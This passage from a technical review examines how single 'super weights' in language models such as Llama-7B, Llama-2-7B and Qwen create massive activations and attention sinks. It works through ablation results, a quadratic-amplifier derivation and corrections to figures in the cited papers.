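| Critical neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

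Any one of the four is almost enough to keep the model working, and the model collapses only when all four are removed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has three critical neurons, behaves similarly. Asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one masked and 46% with two masked. With all three masked, the probability was 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher.

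Part of this pattern follows from the method. The search stops as soon as perplexity has risen tenfold, so the last neuron is always the one that pushes it past that threshold. But the stopping rule doesn't explain why perplexity jumps from about 25 to 1.6 million, far above the threshold.

These two Llama-3.2 models therefore seem to differ from Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, where removing one weight is enough to destroy performance. If masking a neuron removes its whole row of weights and the model barely changes, then no single weight in that row can be indispensable. The models could still have super weights in a wider sense, as a handful of weights that destroy performance only when removed together. This would also help explain why zeroing two large weights in the same models did nothing, even if one of them matters.

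In some models, but not all, the number of critical neurons depends on how large an increase in perplexity is required. The number is three for Gemma-7B whether the required increase is tenfold or 10²⁰-fold. For the DeepSeek model, it is three for any increase up to a thousandfold, but 215 for a 10¹⁰-fold increase. Perplexity in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rises tenfold after 45 neurons are masked, but does not rise a hundredfold even after 1,000. So "collapse" covers very different degrees of damage. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a perplexity of 101 after masking and still predicted text far better than the damaged Llama-7B.

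Qin and colleagues also rescaled the critical neurons instead of removing them. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, halving all seven raised perplexity only from 5.54 to 6.09, and Llama-7B similarly tolerates a halved super weight. Reducing the neurons to 30% of their normal values raised perplexity to 2,194, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing their signs at full size raised it only to 25.8. Keeping these values large evidently matters much more than keeping them exact or even preserving their sign.

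### Models that also process images

Vision-language models combine a language model with an encoder that turns images into vectors. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*. Each is built around a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

They asked both models to describe the object in an image, using 300 images from each of 10 categories, and ranked the neurons by importance. They then masked neurons from the top of the ranking and tested the models on 100 new images per category. They defined a collapse as a tenfold rise in perplexity in one masking step, together with a CLIP score of 22 or less. The CLIP score measures how well a text matches an image, and random pairs score about 15 to 22.

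| Masked part of the language model | LLaVA-1.5, neurons needed | InstructBLIP, neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of W_gate | 5 | 1,200 to 10,600 |
| Outputs of W_down | 4 | 1,000 to 14,400 |

The LLaVA neurons were the same for all 10 categories. In the down-projections, two were in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32. LLaVA-1.5's language model is derived from Llama-2-7B, which has massive activations in two channels and a published super weight in layer 1. The two neurons in layer 1 may well be those two channels.

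The parts that process images were much less fragile. Lu and colleagues had to mask 17 to 30% of LLaVA's vision encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the images. Even then, perplexity rose at most about fourfold, and the model still produced fluent text.

Lu and colleagues infer that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA, but they ranked the two models' neurons by different formulas. They used the size of the activation alone for LLaVA, but multiplied it by the gradient for InstructBLIP. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in the activation would affect the loss. They also acknowledge that their method finds a set of neurons large enough to cause collapse, but not necessarily the smallest such set.

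The gradient may be a poor guide to the values that matter most. If halving or tripling a super weight barely affects a model, a tiny change must have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero and the neuron ranks low. Qin and colleagues saw something similar in their three largest models, where masking up to 1,000 neurons ranked by gradient did only limited damage.

InstructBLIP also may not need a thousand masked neurons to collapse. Its language model, Vicuna-7B, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, and fine-tuning has left super weights in place in every model checked so far. Zeroing the weight at [3968, 7003] in layer 2 of InstructBLIP would show whether the model is more robust or whether the ranking missed its weakest point.

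## How does one weight create a massive activation?

The activation search locates a super weight from two spikes, one in the down-projection's input and one in its output. It doesn't explain where the input spike comes from, or why so few tokens have one. Yu and colleagues only note that multiplying the gate and up projections gives a fairly large value, which the super weight then amplifies. *House of Cards* (2024), a separate study of massive activations, also traces them to the intermediate values of an early MLP block, before W_down is applied.

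Sun and colleagues give the most detailed explanation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, where they followed the largest values through Llama and Qwen models block by block.

### Early blocks add the spike and late blocks cancel it

The tokens that will spike have ordinary activations at first. Then one or two early "step-up" blocks add extreme values to a few of their channels. The residual stream carries these values through the middle of the model, where each block typically changes the channels by only a hundredth to a thousandth of the spike's size. Near the end, one or more "step-down" blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which brings the channels back to normal.

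Sun and colleagues give each attention and MLP block its own number, starting from 1, so the even numbers are MLP blocks. The layer numbers in brackets start from 0, as before.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 4 (MLP, layer 1) | 62 (MLP, layer 30) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8 and 10 (MLP, layers 3 and 4) | 54 (MLP, layer 26) and 55 (attention, layer 27) |
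| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 (MLP, layer 6) | 70 and 72 (MLP, layers 34 and 35) |

Llama-2-7B's step-up block is in layer 1, where Yu and colleagues found its super weight. In LLaVA-1.5, an image-processing model whose language model derives from Llama-2-7B, Lu and colleagues had to mask four down-projection neurons, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30. Llama-2-7B's step-down block may explain the pair in layer 30. Both pairs could involve the same two spiking channels, with the model adding the spike in layer 1 and removing it in layer 30.

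Massive activations seem to emerge in one or two layers. Qwen2.5-7B has two step-up blocks, and Phi-3-mini has super weights in both layer 2 and layer 4. This is evidence against the claim in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that massive activations always emerge in one layer, though in Qwen3-4B they did emerge in the same layer for texts ranging from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

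### How the MLP block amplifies one direction

To see how an ordinary-looking vector can produce an output in the thousands, take a single intermediate channel i. Let g_i and u_i be row i of W_gate and row i of W_up, and let h be the normalised input. The channel's value is

`a_i = SiLU(g_i · h) × (u_i · h)`

SiLU barely changes large positive numbers. For example, it turns 5 into 4.97. Sun and colleagues found that for spiking tokens in Llama-2-7B it acts almost as the identity, so we can drop it:

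`a_i ≈ (g_i · h)(u_i · h)`

The down-projection then adds up these products for each output channel k:

`y_k ≈ Σ_i W_down[k,i] (g_i · h)(u_i · h)`

Every term contains h twice, so doubling h along some direction roughly quadruples the output it produces. We can collect all the weights into one matrix per output channel:

`U_k = Σ_i W_down[k,i] g_i u_iᵀ`

`S_k = ½ (U_k + U_kᵀ)`

`y_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h`

Replacing U_k with its symmetric version S_k doesn't change the result, but it lets us split the output into separate directions. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it only stretches, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. If s_m are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and λ_m their eigenvalues, then

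`hᵀ S_k h = Σ_m λ_m (s_m · h)²`

For most output channels of Llama-2-7B, no eigenvalue stands out. For the channels that spike, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term remains:

`y_k ≈ λ (s · h)²`

Sun and colleagues call this a "directional quadratic amplifier". The output depends almost entirely on how closely h aligns with one trigger direction, s.

RMSNorm fixes the length of h at √d, so s · h = √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Squaring gives

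`y_k ≈ λ · d · cos² θ`

The last line of the derivation in the paper has λ · √d · cos θ instead, which appears to be a slip, since the line before it contains the square. The difference is large. For a width of 4,096, where h has length 64, the two versions give:

| Cosine between h and s | Output with the square | Output without the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,318 λ | 57.6 λ |
| 0.5 | 1,024 λ | 32 λ |
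| 0.05 | 10 λ | 3.2 λ |
| 0.016 (typical size for a random direction) | 1 λ | 1 λ |

Because the cosine is squared, a token with a cosine of 0.9 gets an output 324 times as large as a token with a cosine of 0.05. If λ were about 0.8, the well-aligned token's output would be roughly 2,600, about the size of the largest massive activation in Llama-2-7B, and the other token's output would be 8.

### Where the super weight enters

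The super weight is one of the factors W_down[k,i] in the sum for U_k. In Llama-2-7B, k is 2533 and i is 7890. If this term is much larger than the others, then S_k is approximately

`½ W_down[k,i] (g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ)`

This matrix has at most two eigenvalues that aren't zero. If c is the cosine of the angle between g_i and u_i, they are

`½ W_down[k,i] · ‖g_i‖ · ‖u_i‖ · (c + 1)` and `½ W_down[k,i] · ‖g_i‖ · ‖u_i‖ · (c − 1)`

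The large eigenvalue is proportional to the super weight, but it also depends on the gate and up rows. If the rows point the same way, c is 1, the larger eigenvalue is the full product of the super weight and the lengths of the two rows, and the other is zero. If the rows are at right angles, there are two eigenvalues of half that size with opposite signs, and there is no single trigger direction. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the gate and up rows are nearly collinear for the intermediate channels with unusually large down-projection entries.

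For example, suppose both rows have length 0.8 and point along s, and the down-projection entry is 1.5. A token whose cosine with s is 0.9 gives g_i · h = u_i · h = 0.8 × 57.6, or about 46. The product of the two projections is about 2,120, and multiplying by the down-projection entry gives about 3,190. None of the three factors is extreme for a network of this kind, but the result is large because both projections respond to the same direction.

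The gate and up rows therefore select the token, and the super weight passes the result on to a residual channel. This fits the finding in *House of Cards* that the intermediate values are already massive before the down-projection.

A super weight may not be among the largest weights in the model, but it can be enormous compared with the rest of its column, which holds all the weights that multiply the same intermediate value. Comparing weights within a column may therefore be a better way to find super weights than comparing them across the whole model. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) picks out columns whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times their median weight. This rule recovers the known super weights of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B without running the model.

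### Why the same channels spike together

The spiking channels of Llama-2-7B have nearly the same trigger direction. When a token lines up with it, all of them spike at once. Their sizes also keep an almost fixed ratio, because the token's alignment cancels out:

`y_k / y_m ≈ λ_k (s · h)² / λ_m (s · h)² = λ_k / λ_m`

This happens most simply when one intermediate channel feeds several residual channels. Phi-3-mini's six super weights have this layout.

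This may also explain why the directory of super weights published by Yu and colleagues seems incomplete. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in channels 2100 and 4743 of Llama-2-13B, but the directory lists only one super weight for that model, in row 4743. Llama-2-7B similarly has two spiking channels and one listed weight. A single intermediate spike probably feeds both channels in each model, and the search follows only the larger output.

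### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text and checked whether it spiked. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did. The share was above 98% in all seven Llama and Qwen models they tested. The same tokens rarely spiked at later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't spike at the start were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed from their random starting values, probably because they seldom appeared in the training data.

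So the first token spikes because of its position, not its meaning. But Llama adds no position information to the residual stream, so the model needs some other way to recognise the first token. Sun and colleagues point to attention. The first token can only attend to itself, so the softmax gives it a share of 1 in every head, whatever its query and key. The attention block then reduces to a fixed linear map:

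`attention(h) = W_VO h`

Here W_VO combines the value and output matrices of all heads. The first token always goes through this map, which turns it towards s, while later tokens receive a mixture of information that changes with the text.

In Llama-2-7B, intermediate channel 7890 feeds the super weight. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the first token aligns with this channel's gate weights, while the channel stays suppressed for the other tokens. This supports the alignment part of the explanation but doesn't show that the attention map causes the alignment.

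Full stops and line breaks seem to reach the same state in a different way. According to Sun and colleagues, the vectors for these tokens point in nearly the same direction as RMSNorm's learned scale, so they are unusually large after normalisation. Many heads then attend mostly to the token itself, much as the first token can attend only to itself. However, this doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break produces a massive activation in Llama-2-7B, since later full stops start with the same vector.

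*House of Cards* reports that Mistral-7B is an exception to the first-token rule because its massive activations appear at the first full stop. If the text starts with the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence, they appear at that token instead. If the special token comes after the full stop, they appear at both. Whether a token has a massive activation can therefore depend on the tokens before it.

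### Does the explanation hold in other models?

The derivation above replaced SiLU with the identity. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this approximation on the first token in six models by comparing the vector W_gate h before and after SiLU. If SiLU were the identity, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1.

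| Model | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption roughly holds only for Llama-2-7B. But the test covers thousands of intermediate channels, and the amplifier needs the assumption to hold only for the few that produce the spike. SiLU can set most of the other channels to nearly zero and still leave those few almost unchanged.

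Their own derivation shows how. Suppose one channel j of the normalised input has a large positive value x. SiLU keeps an intermediate channel i if W_gate[i,j] is positive and suppresses it if that weight is negative. For large x, the output approaches

`y_k ≈ x² Σ_i W_down[k,i] · W_gate[i,j] · W_up[i,j]`

where the sum covers only the intermediate channels with a positive gate weight. The output is still quadratic, but it no longer requires SiLU to act as the identity everywhere.

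In Llama-3.2-1B, the input channel is number 894. For one text, its value was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the others. When this channel's value is large, a single column of W_down supplies almost the entire output. Mao and colleagues tested the block by feeding it random vectors. The block produced massive activations when they moved the largest value to channel 894, but not when they moved that value to either of two other channels.

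So a large value in this channel is enough to cause a spike, but their other experiment suggests it isn't necessary. They changed the channel's value on the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The token's share of attention stayed near 89% for all values down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. The rest of the first token's vector must therefore be enough to sustain the attention sink.

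Super weights usually lie in W_down, perhaps because a single down-projection weight can carry a neuron's output to a residual channel, whereas the products g_i · h and u_i · h each sum contributions from thousands of input channels. Setting one of those input channels to zero on the first token has the same effect on that token as deleting every gate and up weight that reads the channel. If the attention sink survives, it does not require any of those weights.

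RMSNorm's learned scale also helps create the spike. In the layer of Qwen3-4B where the spike emerges, Shi and colleagues found that normalisation with this scale makes the first token's vector much longer than the others. This fits the derivation if we fold the scale into the gate and up rows, as before. Removing the RMSNorm step before that layer's MLP made the spike much smaller. After the MLP itself was removed, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. Both tests are crude because they give parts of the model inputs unlike any they received in training.

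### GPT-2 has massive activations without a gate

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses an older MLP block with two matrices:

`MLP(h) = W_out GELU(W_in h)`

This leaves out the bias terms. GELU is a smooth function much like SiLU. There is no second projection to multiply by, so large outputs grow roughly in proportion to the input instead of its square.

GPT-2 also recognises the first token more directly, because it adds a learned vector for each position, p_1, p_2 and so on, to the token vectors. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the version with 124 million parameters. They passed the first position's vector alone through the first MLP block and computed

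`p_1 + MLP(p_1)`

The result has extreme values in channels 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. So the massive activations come from the first position's encoding, which the MLP transforms in a fixed way.

To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code. They measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each sample gave to the first position.

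| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Zero the first token's own vector, keep its position vector | 56.1% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| Swap the raw position vectors' directions in the first MLP's output | 55.7% |
| Swap the MLP-transformed position vectors' directions there | 3.5% |
| Skip all MLP blocks | 28.3% |

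The first position's vector matters after the MLP has transformed it, but the first token's identity hardly does, which agrees with the vocabulary test on Llama and Qwen. However, these experiments measured attention, not the size of the spike. Skipping every MLP also left half of the attention in place, so the MLPs aren't the only source of that attention.

Sun and colleagues tested the gate's role more directly by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the MLP blocks.

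| Block design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, with a gate | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| GELU, without a gate | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| A single linear layer | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks in place of MLP blocks | 637 | 10.8 |

Massive activations therefore do not require a gate. The GELU model produced its spike in a single step, as the SwiGLU model did, while the linear and attention-only models built up smaller spikes over several layers. Neither this experiment nor the GPT-2 study tested whether a single weight caused the spike, so models without a gate may have massive activations but no super weights.

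### What remains without the super weight

Yu and colleagues report that removing Llama-7B's super weight shrinks the massive activation by 75%. They don't identify the source of the remaining 25%, but it is most likely other weights in the same row, since every intermediate channel contributes to the sum for channel 3968.

Other models provide some evidence that more than one weight can contribute to the spike. In Llama-2-7B, Mao and colleagues found that two columns of W_down, 7890 and 10411, write a similar pattern to the same few residual channels. Column 7890 contains the super weight, so column 10411 would still supply part of the spike without it. Llama-13B has two super weights in one row. One could check this in Llama-7B by listing the roughly 11,000 products `W_down[3968,k] · a_k` in layer 2 for the spiking token.

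A compression experiment on Llama-2-7B gives weaker support. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) concludes that restoring the super weight after compression is necessary but not sufficient to restore the massive activation. A method that also kept other important weights, largely in the same columns as the known outliers, recovered 95% of the activation's magnitude. But results were similar in a layer without a super weight, so the finding may be more informative about compression than about the activation.

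If the contributions simply add up, multiplying Llama-7B's super weight by a factor f changes the activation to

`(0.25 + 0.75 f) × its original size`

Halving the weight would leave 62.5% of the activation, and Llama-7B works normally at that level. Zeroing it leaves 25%, and the model collapses. Qin and colleagues saw a similar threshold in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which kept working with its critical neurons at 50% of their normal values but not at 30%.

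RMSNorm alone can't explain this threshold. In the earlier example, a spike cut from 2,000 to 500 would still be about 64 after normalisation. If later layers depended only on the normalised spike, a quarter of the original spike should be enough to keep the model working.

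## Why does the model fail when the massive activation is gone?

Later blocks never receive the massive activation at its full size, because RMSNorm first rescales each token's vector to a fixed length. The effect of losing the spike therefore depends on how the rescaled vector changes. Suppose a token has 4,096 channels and every entry apart from the spike has size 1:

| Size of the spike | Spike after RMSNorm | Other entries after RMSNorm |
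|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 64.0 | 0.026 |
| 625 | 63.7 | 0.10 |
| No spike | – | about 1 |

The middle row corresponds to Llama-7B without its super weight, if the quarter of the activation that remains is still in the same channel.

Removing the spike entirely also magnifies the token's other values about 39-fold. The later layers then receive only these values from the token, although the values had almost no influence on those layers during training.

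### From spike to attention sink

With the spike in place, the rescaled vector is nearly the same for every spiking token. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, the two largest activations in Llama-2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507. RMSNorm reduces them to about 55 and −32, and everything else is close to zero. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different spiking tokens in the same model pointed in various directions before the block that adds the spike, and in almost exactly the same direction after it.

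An attention head multiplies this vector by its key matrix W_K. Only two columns of the matrix matter, the ones that multiply the spiking channels:

`key ≈ 55 · w_a − 32 · w_b`

(This leaves out the rotation that Llama applies to keys and queries to encode position.) The key is therefore almost the same for any text, as if it were one of the head's parameters.

In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match the spiking token's key much better than they match the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spiking token becomes an attention sink. In other heads, the queries match both kinds of key about equally well, and no sink forms.

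Sun, Chen and colleagues looked at the attention scores in Llama-2-7B before the softmax. From the first layer after the spike appears, ordinary tokens mostly gave each other negative scores and gave the spiking tokens slightly positive ones. A small positive score can be enough to attract most of the attention. For example, suppose a head gives a score of 1 to the sink and −6 to each of 100 ordinary tokens. The softmax then gives the sink

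`e¹ / (e¹ + 100 · e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.92`

or 92% of the attention. If the sink's score also drops to −6, its share falls to 1%, and the head's output becomes an even average of all 101 tokens.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

The softmax shares always add up to 1, so a head can't give zero attention to everything, even when no earlier token is relevant. It can instead attend mostly to a sink whose value vector adds little to the output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a head as roughly switched off, because the value vector of the first token, which acts as the sink, is close to zero.

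The same head may be active on another text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ranked 20,000 web texts by how strongly they produced sinks in Pythia 410M, a small open model. Texts at the top and bottom of the ranking differed in sink strength mainly in the middle and late layers, while the early layers spread their attention similarly for both. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore interpret the sink as a learned gate that regulates how much each head contributes to a given text.

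The model may fail because many attention heads lose their sink. Llama-7B has 29 layers after the one that creates its massive activation, with 32 heads each, or 928 in total. If many of these heads lose their sink, they add averages of unrelated tokens to the residual stream at every position, and each layer then works with the errors of the layers before it. Repeated averaging also makes the tokens' vectors more alike, which would leave the model with less information about the context. That would fit the shift towards common words in the damaged model's predictions, although no experiment has traced the shift to lost sinks.

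Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the sink's contribution matters in itself. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output in Llama-2-7B into the part from the spiking tokens and the part from all other tokens. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the part from the spiking tokens was nearly identical at every position, and it looked much the same for other inputs. They conclude that the model uses the sink to add a constant vector, which later computation may need.

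In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, each attention head has a learned extra score that takes up attention without adding anything to the output, so a head can turn off without a sink token. Yet these models still have massive activations and sinks on the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the models still need the massive activation to supply a constant. But the sinks could also persist because they developed first in training and there was little pressure to remove them.

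### Setting the activations to their mean

The idea that massive activations act as fixed biases comes from the ablation experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues, in which zeroing the activations ruined WikiText perplexity and setting them to their mean left it unchanged. They calculated the means from 100 texts in RedPajama, a collection of training data. The pattern was the same on web text (C4), on books (PG-19), and in average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests:

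| Model and intervention | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unchanged | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95 |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | 36.75 |
| Set to their mean | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94 |
| Llama-2-13B, unchanged | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50 |
| Set to their mean | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92 |

Three of the five tests have two options per question and the other two have four, so guessing would average 40%. After zeroing, both models scored slightly below that.

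The mean works so well as a substitute because the values hardly vary. The largest activation in Llama-2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 around its average of 2,557, or about 6%. In the larger model the figure is about 1%. A typical activation varies by more than its average size.

This is strong evidence that the exact values carry no information about the text that these models need. But the intervention left the activations on the tokens where they arose, and in Llama-2-7B one of those tokens is the first full stop or line break, whose position varies between texts. So the values are constant, but their location partly depends on the input, unlike an ordinary bias term, which is added at every position.

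As described above, zeroing also magnifies the token's other values as a side effect. The collapse could therefore come from losing the constant, from the unfamiliar values that replace it, or both.

Image models also support the fixed-bias interpretation. Some versions of DINOv2 have four extra "register" tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Their designers thought the registers collected information about the image as a whole. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in one register of the largest version. They replaced all four registers, in every layer, with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, changed by at most 0.2 points in all four model sizes. So at least for classification, the registers can hold the same values for every image.

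### Removing the spike removes the sinks

If the spike creates the sinks, a model without it should have none. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B. In the first layer, they kept the MLP block from adding anything to the first token, and left every other token and every weight alone:

`x_first (after layer 0) = x_first + attention output`

They measured sinks by the share of heads in a layer that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. This share is normally between 85% and 100% in the layers after the spike appears. When they removed the MLP's contribution, the share was zero in every layer, and the first token's vector was never more than twice as long as the others, instead of hundreds of times as long.

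This shows that the first token cannot become a sink in this model without the MLP's output. But the intervention removed all 4,096 values that the MLP adds, and only a few of them form the spike. It also measured attention sinks and vector lengths but not perplexity, so it did not test the effect on prediction.

The link between spikes and sinks is stronger in some models than in others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared six models layer by layer and found an average correlation of 0.58 between changes in the first token's length and changes in the number of sinks. They also mention models in which sinks persisted after a similar removal. In GPT-2, about half of the attention to the first position remained when Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped every MLP block. Models trained with different normalisation can form sinks without spikes, so a spike is only one way to build a sink. But a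 trained model whose sinks depend on a spike can't switch to another way of building them once the spike is removed.

### Does the loss of compression matter?

The same intervention changed a second property of Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of many models, the token vectors seem to collapse onto very few directions, which researchers call a compression valley. To measure it, one stacks the vectors of all tokens into a matrix, with one row per token, and computes its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, from largest to smallest. Each one measures how strongly the matrix extends in one direction. The entropy is then

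`H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j`, where `p_j = σ_j² / Σ_i σ_i²`

The entropy is close to zero when a single direction accounts for almost everything. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, it normally falls to about 0.02, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 without the MLP's contribution to the first token.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a massive activation makes this compression unavoidable. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value satisfies σ_1² ≥ M, because the matrix extends at least that far in the direction of the first token. All the squared singular values add up to M + R, so

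`p_1 ≥ M / (M + R)`

If 1,000 tokens have ordinary entries of size 0.2 and the first token has one spike of 2,500, then M is about 6.25 million and R is about 164,000, so a single direction accounts for at least 97% of the total. The full theorem adds a term for how closely the other tokens align with the first, but this term is small in practice.

The proof also shows why the loss of compression is a poor explanation for the collapse. The first token can dominate the matrix while the other 999 vectors remain as varied as before. RMSNorm rescales each token separately before a block uses it, so every row has the same length and the first token makes up only a thousandth of the total. A change in the entropy of the raw matrix therefore needn't affect what later layers receive from ordinary tokens. Losing the sinks does affect those tokens, because it changes what the attention heads add to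 them.

### Why a quarter of the spike may not be enough

Llama-7B collapses without its super weight even though RMSNorm would still turn the remaining quarter of the spike into a value of almost 64. This is possibly because the remaining spike is in a different channel, which would change the key that each head computes. Yu and colleagues tracked the largest value in each layer's output, which need not come from the same channel before and after the removal.

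This effect could be large in Llama-2-7B. Its published super weight feeds channel 2533, which probably holds the larger of the first token's two spikes. If zeroing the weight removes only that spike, the other, about −1,507, remains. After RMSNorm, the values in the two channels would then change from 55 and −32 to 0 and −64. The first token would still have a very large activation, but its vector would have turned by about 59 degrees, and the attention heads' queries may no longer match the new key.

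When Qin and colleagues reversed the signs of all seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, perplexity rose only to 25.8, which suggests that the direction needn't be exact. The softmax example may explain why. Reversing the key changes the sink's score from 1 to −1, which is still far above −6, so the sink would keep about 60% of the attention. Losing one of two spikes differs because the two columns of the key matrix no longer balance each other. Recording which channel holds the remaining quarter in Llama-7B would test this explanation.

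### Restoring the activation after removing the weight

If a super weight matters only because it creates the massive activation, putting the activation back should repair the model. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B, restored the activation in the layer where it first appears, and repeated their tests.

| Accuracy, % | Original | Without the super weight | Activation restored | Share of the loss regained |
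|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 75.29 | 39.60 | 54.63 | 42% |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81 | 19.80 | 26.60 | 31% |
| SciQ | 94.60 | 39.40 | 61.70 | 40% |
| PIQA | 78.67 | 59.90 | 67.95 | 43% |
| LAMBADA | 73.51 | 0.52 | 12.79 | 17% |
| HellaSwag | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.93 | 100% |
| WinoGrande | 70.01 | 56.12 | 70.01 | 100% |
| Average | 70.11 | 35.14 | 50.09 | 43% |

Yu and colleagues report that restoring the activation recovered about 42% of the lost quality, and they conclude that the activation explains only part of the super weight's effect.

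The HellaSwag and WinoGrande results look like mistakes. Both match the original model's results to two decimal places, while the model recovered less than half of its lost score on every other test. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a model that is still badly damaged is very unlikely to match the original by chance. Someone may have copied the two numbers from the original model's row.

The paper's text gives the restored average as 49.94 instead of 50.09, but the text may also be wrong. If 49.94 and the other five scores are correct, HellaSwag and WinoGrande would total about one point less than in the table, which would still be a nearly complete recovery.

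Without the two doubtful tests, average accuracy rises from 31.8% to 44.7%, which recovers 31% of the loss from the original model's 72.8%. All five remaining tests improved, so the direction of the result is credible, but the 42% figure is probably too high.

Perplexity recovered much less, falling from 1,211 to 721 on WikiText-2 and from 764 to 476 on C4. Measured by the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, this undoes about 10% of the damage in both cases. A model with a perplexity of 721 is still broken, even if it has regained some ability to choose among fixed answers.

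### What else can the weight do?

For each token, the super weight adds only one product, its own value times that of intermediate channel 7003. Adding this product back on every token would therefore restore the model completely. So if Yu and colleagues restored the activation at its proper value, the remaining 90% of the loss must come from losing the product on other tokens.

Those tokens may include other spiking ones. Yu and colleagues describe a single super activation, but Llama-2-7B has massive activations on both the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues also found them on other punctuation marks and on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". If Llama-7B has more than one spiking token and the experiment restored only one, we would expect a partial recovery even if losing the massive activations caused all of the damage.

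Ordinary tokens could also account for some of the failure. Their values in intermediate channel 7003 are small, so each would lose only a small amount in a single output channel. But the loss affects every position in the text, and later layers may rely on that output channel. Yu and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, pointing out that the super weight acts on all tokens.

An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities by zeroing the weight and adding its product back on the first token only, then on every spiking token, and finally on the ordinary tokens alone. If adding it back on every spiking token returned perplexity to about 5.67, the super weight would matter only through massive activations.

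### Weakening a sink and removing it

Shi and colleagues argue that sinks are useful but too rigid, so weakening them improves a model. They worked with Qwen3-4B, whose massive activation is on the first token. In each layer after the one where the activation appears, they zeroed some channels of the first token's vector at the input to attention, starting with those that have the largest learned scale in RMSNorm. They fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, then measured its average accuracy on five tests.

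| Channels set to zero on the first token | Masked only after fine-tuning | Masked during fine-tuning too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43% | – |
| 10% | 64.91% | 64.92% |
| 30% | 64.88% | 64.73% |
| 50% | 64.74% | 64.76% |
| 70% | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| All | 37.89% | 62.24% |

The gains from partial masking are tiny. After fine-tuning with 10% masked, the largest improvement was on ARC-Challenge, with about 10 more correct answers out of 1,172 questions. Shi and colleagues repeated each test three times with different random seeds, but this doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of questions. The average score improved at every partial masking level, so partial masking may help slightly, but these gains are weak evidence that the original sink was harmful.

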